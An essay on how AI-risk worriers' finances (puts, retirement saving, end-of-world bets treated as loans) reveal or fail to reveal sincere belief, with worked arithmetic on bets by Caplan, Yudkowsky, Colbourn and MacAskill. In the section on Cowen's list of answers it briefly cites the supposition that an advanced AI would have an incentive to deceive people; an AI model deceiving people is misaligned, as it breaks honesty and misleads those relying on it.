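Suppose half of all sincere worriers expect a crash they would survive, half of those think puts are worth the price, and a third of those buy some. Then only about 8 percent of sincere worriers own puts. Suppose 2 percent of insincere worriers also own them, for ordinary reasons. An observer who initially gives a worrier a 50 percent chance of being sincere should lower it to 48 percent after learning that the person owns no puts, or raise it to 81 percent after learning that the person owns some.

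Cowen's argument is stronger against a group than against one person. With the same made-up numbers, the chance that none of 100 sincere worriers would own puts is only about 1 in 6,000. But nobody has published a count, and Cowen named an exception on Marginal Revolution in 2024, the writer Aella, who he believes is in essence short the market. If a survey did find no puts, the most likely explanation might be that far fewer than a third of people get around to buying them.

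### Do only short positions reveal what people believe?

Cowen dismisses long positions as "easy bets" and says on Marginal Revolution that shorts "reveal your true soul". He has a point, because a put usually loses money if its owner is wrong, while an index fund usually makes money whatever its owner believes.

This doesn't apply to a large holding in one company. Someone with 80 percent of their savings in Nvidia takes a risk that an index fund would spread out, and investors can't expect extra returns for risks they could easily have avoided. Taking that risk without extra expected return shows a strong belief in the boom, but it doesn't show whether the investor thinks AI is dangerous.

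Puts are also ambiguous evidence of what someone believes about AI. Michael Burry bought puts on Palantir because he thinks AI is overrated, but someone who expects an AI disaster could own the same puts.

Cowen also counts "implicit" shorts. Someone who sells $100,000 of shares out of fear and keeps the cash gives up about $5,000 a year on average, if shares return 5 percentage points more than cash. That is as much as Cowen wants people to spend on puts. Yet his 2024 list of bad answers includes "Well, I am not buying stocks!" He is right to reject that answer from people who would never have bought shares anyway, but people who sold their shares because of AI can fairly give it.

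### The other nine answers

Cowen calls the answers on his list "first-order wrong". He means that people use them to dismiss the question, and he concedes that better versions may exist. He leaves readers to work out most of the mistakes.

Some of the answers come from people who know little about finance. When someone asks "Why should I have to gamble?", Cowen replies that a short position is a hedge, given their other views. Others say "I don't know how to short the market," but puts are simple to buy. A better answer would be that they had checked the price of a distant put and found it too high given how likely they think a crash is.

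Cowen has never heard anyone promise to study finance, or to short the market once AI is good enough to explain how. He finds it odd that people expect AI to be capable of destroying humanity but not of helping them with a trade. AI can certainly explain how to buy a put, but it can't easily settle whether the put is worth its price, which professional investors such as AQR and Universa have argued about for years.

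People who say they don't know when the world will end can still hold a put, because they can renew it every year. They would have a better case for not holding one if they pointed out that the premiums add up over a long wait.

"Did the stock market predict Hitler and WWII?" is a badly chosen example, because bond investors saw that war coming. They overlooked the danger in 1914, but Cowen counts such failures as another reason to buy puts. The stronger objection is that if investors notice the danger only in the last few days, the owner of a put has little time to sell it and use the money.

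People who object that they couldn't cash in if the world ended very suddenly are right about that case, but they ignore the other possible futures. They need to say how much of the risk comes from a sudden end and why nobody else would be convinced before it. The answer on Cowen's list suggests a reason others might not be convinced, which is that an advanced AI would have an incentive to deceive people. Anyone who relies on this reason shouldn't also expect the next alarming incident to persuade the public.

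Other people who worry about AI say that they won't need money if the world ends, or that things will be great if it doesn't. Together, these answers are a good reason not to buy puts, but also to stop saving. Someone who gives both and still pays as much as possible into a pension isn't following their own argument. They could defend the pension by adding a third possibility, that they survive but lose their wages to AI.

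In the last two answers, some worriers cite their gains on Nvidia shares as evidence that they were right, and others ask why they should short the market when Nvidia pays so much better. Such gains are not evidence of danger, and Cowen isn't asking anyone to sell the shares. But the worriers deserve credit, because Nvidia's rise wasn't obvious in advance. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, asked on the forum LessWrong, "How can I bet on short timelines?" One reader with similar views considered Nvidia, which was then worth $360 billion and would have to rise about sixfold to become the world's most valuable company. The reader found it hard to give this more than a 15 percent chance within a decade. By March 2026 Nvidia was worth more than ten times its 2020 value.

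### Betting on the end of the world

Caplan prefers direct bets to inferences from portfolios. He wrote on Econlib (2016) that he used to think people who bet were fools, but had come to think that people who don't are "knaves". A reader objected that very cautious people may refuse good odds even on something they firmly believe.

Nobody can collect on a bet after extinction, so the optimist has to pay first. Caplan paid Yudkowsky 100 dollars in January 2017 (Caplan 2017). Yudkowsky owes him 200 dollars, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then.

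This is a 13-year loan. Its real interest rate r satisfies

100 × (1 + r)^13 = 200

which gives r ≈ 5.5 percent. Caplan himself describes the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below that level. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differs from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either.

Suppose a borrower discounts future money at 2 percent a year after inflation. Repaying 200 dollars in 13 years then costs them about 155 dollars today (200/1.02^13). If the chance of extinction before the deadline is p, the expected cost is (1 − p) × 155 dollars, which is less than 100 dollars if p is above about 35 percent.

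Yudkowsky's bet implies that he thought extinction by 2030 was at least 35 percent likely only if he couldn't borrow any more at 2 percent and had to choose between the bet and nothing. If he could borrow at that rate, he would owe a bank only 129 dollars in 2030, and he would owe nothing in either case if everyone was dead, so a loan would be better for him at any probability of extinction. Kokotajlo makes this argument in *How can I bet on short timelines*, where he writes that a cheap loan beats any bet, even one that pays up front.

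Yudkowsky had another motive. He had just lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one on the Go program AlphaGo's match against the champion Lee Sedol and one on the 2016 presidential election. Caplan had won all of his own bets. Yudkowsky joked that he wanted to exploit Caplan's record by having him bet on the survival of the world, and he warned readers that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a firm view.

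Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has twice accepted much more expensive terms. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes the larger bet, and *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes the other.

| Bet | Paid at the start | Repaid if humanity survives, plus inflation | Real interest rate | Chance of extinction at which the borrower breaks even |
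|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 in 2030 | 5.5% | 35% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in January 2028 | 21% | 46% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 in 2030 | At least 19% | About 46% |

Vasco Grilo sent the €10,000 directly to PauseAI. Colbourn thought he had about a 50 percent chance of never having to repay it, so the terms were roughly fair by his own estimate. One commenter said he could do better by borrowing the money elsewhere and repaying about €15,000. Colbourn replied that banks won't lend to him because he has no stable income. He could have borrowed against his cryptocurrency at about 10 percent a year and owed about €14,200 by January 2028, but the rate might have risen and he would have put his collateral at risk.

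Colbourn says in the comments on Grilo's post that he bet mainly to show how serious he is. Someone who accepts worse terms than necessary in order to be seen betting is probably sincere, but the bet is weaker evidence of what probability they have in mind.

### Can the borrower enjoy the money?

Someone who takes 100 dollars and sets aside 200 to guarantee repayment has less to spend than before. If the world then ends, they die with that money unspent. According to this objection, the bet can't benefit even someone who is right about extinction.

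The objection fails if the borrower plans to repay from later income, as most borrowers do. Yudkowsky could spend the 100 dollars at once and earn 200 shortly before the deadline, or afterward if Caplan gave him an extra year. But the lender has to trust someone who doesn't expect to be alive when the debt is due.

A house would be better security than cash, because its owner can live in it in the meantime. Colbourn looked into this but heard that courts probably wouldn't enforce such a contract, so he relies on his reputation instead. He is also borrowing to fund PauseAI rather than for his own enjoyment, and he thinks money given to it in 2024 does far more than twice as much good as money given at the end of 2027.

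Trust limits the lenders as well. Several people, some of them worried about AI themselves, offered to bet against Colbourn, and one was willing to bet up to six figures. Caplan says "Bah!" to the idea of extinction by AI and stands to earn at least 19 percent a year after inflation, yet he staked only 250 dollars. That small stake does not show that he secretly expects the world to end.

Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, and thinks they obviously would if they were serious. But at the interest rates households pay on unsecured loans, heavy borrowing makes sense only for someone nearly certain that the end is close.

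### Why sincere people may live normally

Some people do act on the warning. Nate Soares hasn't added to his retirement account for a decade and thinks humanity probably has less than ten years left (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). He said so in an interview with Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic (TechSpot, 2026, *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement*). The S&P 500 more than tripled over that decade, so he has given up large gains if he lives to retire.

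*他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (不懂经, 2026) is a translation of a Business Insider article about others in the AI world who are spending their savings. Kokotajlo told Business Insider that he has less money every year. Reporters look for people like this, so these cases show that such believers exist but not how common they are.

Even someone who thinks extinction is very likely has reason to invest for the futures in which they survive. This helps explain why they might hold an ordinary portfolio, but it is a weaker explanation for saving an ordinary amount, because saving should fall as the danger rises.

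The psychologist Paul Bloom describes a computer scientist who told a festival audience that AI had a 99 percent chance of wiping out humanity within about ten years. Bloom later asked him whether he was saving for retirement, and he avoided the question. If he was saving as usual, that would be hard to reconcile with believing in a 99 percent chance of extinction, though not with believing in a 10 percent chance.

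Habit and social pressure also matter. Employers take pension contributions out of people's pay automatically, and someone who wants to stop contributing may find it hard to explain why to their spouse. Campaigners have a further reason to live normally, because a lawmaker may not trust an expert who has cashed in their pension and bought a bunker, though the same lawmaker might call the expert insincere for not doing so.

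People who learn that they are dying offer a test of how far beliefs change spending. In *Bequest and Tax Planning* (2007), the economist Wojciech Kopczuk compared the estates of wealthy Americans who died after an illness of months or years with those of people who died suddenly. The estates of those who had been ill were worth 15 to 20 percent less on their tax returns, and medical bills and lost income didn't explain the difference. Kopczuk concluded that these people had rearranged their affairs to reduce estate tax, and that they hadn't done so earlier because they wanted to keep their wealth while they were alive.

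Dying people are an imperfect comparison for people who expect extinction, because they may be too ill to enjoy spending and most have heirs. A healthy person who expects everyone to die has more reason to spend. Still, if people facing their own certain death mostly keep their money, we shouldn't expect many people to spend their savings because of an abstract argument about AI.

### Better evidence of belief

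Someone's choice of work is usually better evidence of what they believe than their brokerage account. The Business Insider article describes a young researcher, under the pseudonym Henry, who thinks AI has about a 50 percent chance of threatening everyone's survival within a few years. He works at a small safety laboratory, has sworn off dating to concentrate on the work, and gives a third of his income to AI safety groups. On a salary of $150,000, that would be $50,000 a year, five to ten times what Cowen wants people to spend on puts. Henry is also building a shelter against engineered diseases, which he expects to cost less than $10,000, including three years of food.

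Taking a job at an AI company, even in safety, is also weak evidence that someone fears AI, because the job may pay very well. Leaving such a job, or giving away much of the pay, is better evidence.

Making a dated forecast takes little effort, but it puts the forecaster's reputation at stake. Kokotajlo wrote in 2020 that he saw about a 50 percent chance that humanity would pass the point of no return on AI by 2030. Because he gave a date, readers will soon be able to judge his forecast, which they couldn't do with an undated warning.

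If a bet is on an event that comes before any catastrophe, the winner can still collect. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes one such bet, made in August. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and the investor Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted American output per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year, at any time up to the end of 2033. A rebound from a recession doesn't count.

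At these odds, MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. If a dollar would do them half as much good in so rich an economy, they need a chance of about 33 percent to break even. MacAskill has reduced this problem by asking that any winnings go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks. Nobody has to put up money in advance, so the bet doesn't tie up anyone's savings.

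This is a bet on rapid growth, and an optimist could make it just as readily. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet that also covers bad outcomes. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. Caplan judges whether it has.

A bet that governments will halt AI development would show fear of AI more directly. Suppose a contract costs 20 cents and pays one dollar if a halt happens. A worrier thinks humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving with a halt and a 45 percent chance without one, so a dollar saved for later is worth twice as much to them after a halt. They should buy the contract if they think the chance of a halt is above about 11 percent, while someone unafraid of AI should buy only if they think it is at least 20 percent. So a worrier may be right to buy even if they expect to lose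 money on average.

Kokotajlo has also suggested bets that aren't settled in money, since he mostly wants knowledge and help. In one version, for five years a person with longer timelines would act as if his were correct, and then he would act as if theirs were. *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* (kokotajlod, 2020) proposes paying a skeptic now in return for a promise that, if they later come around to his view, they will admit he was right and give him a platform. Nobody could enforce such deals, but they offer people who think time is short something more useful than a late payout.

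### Does sincerity matter to whether the warning is true?

The arguments that AI is dangerous would be just as strong or weak if everyone making them were insincere. Sincerity matters more to people who can't judge those arguments and rely on what experts say they believe. They are misled if an expert publicly puts the risk at 50 percent while privately thinking it is 5 percent.

Soares's lack of pension contributions is good evidence that he believes his warning, but not that the warning is correct. Followers of the American preacher William Miller also acted on their beliefs in 1844, when they gave away property and left crops in the fields because they expected Christ to return on October 22.

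Cowen goes a little further and suggests that the worriers may already sense intuitively that AI won't be so bad. Some of them may feel calmer than their arguments imply, but they would probably feel calm whether or not the danger was real, because people form such feelings in ordinary life, where catastrophes on this scale don't happen. In the early 1980s, many Americans expected a world war and went on saving anyway, and their saving didn't show how close war was.
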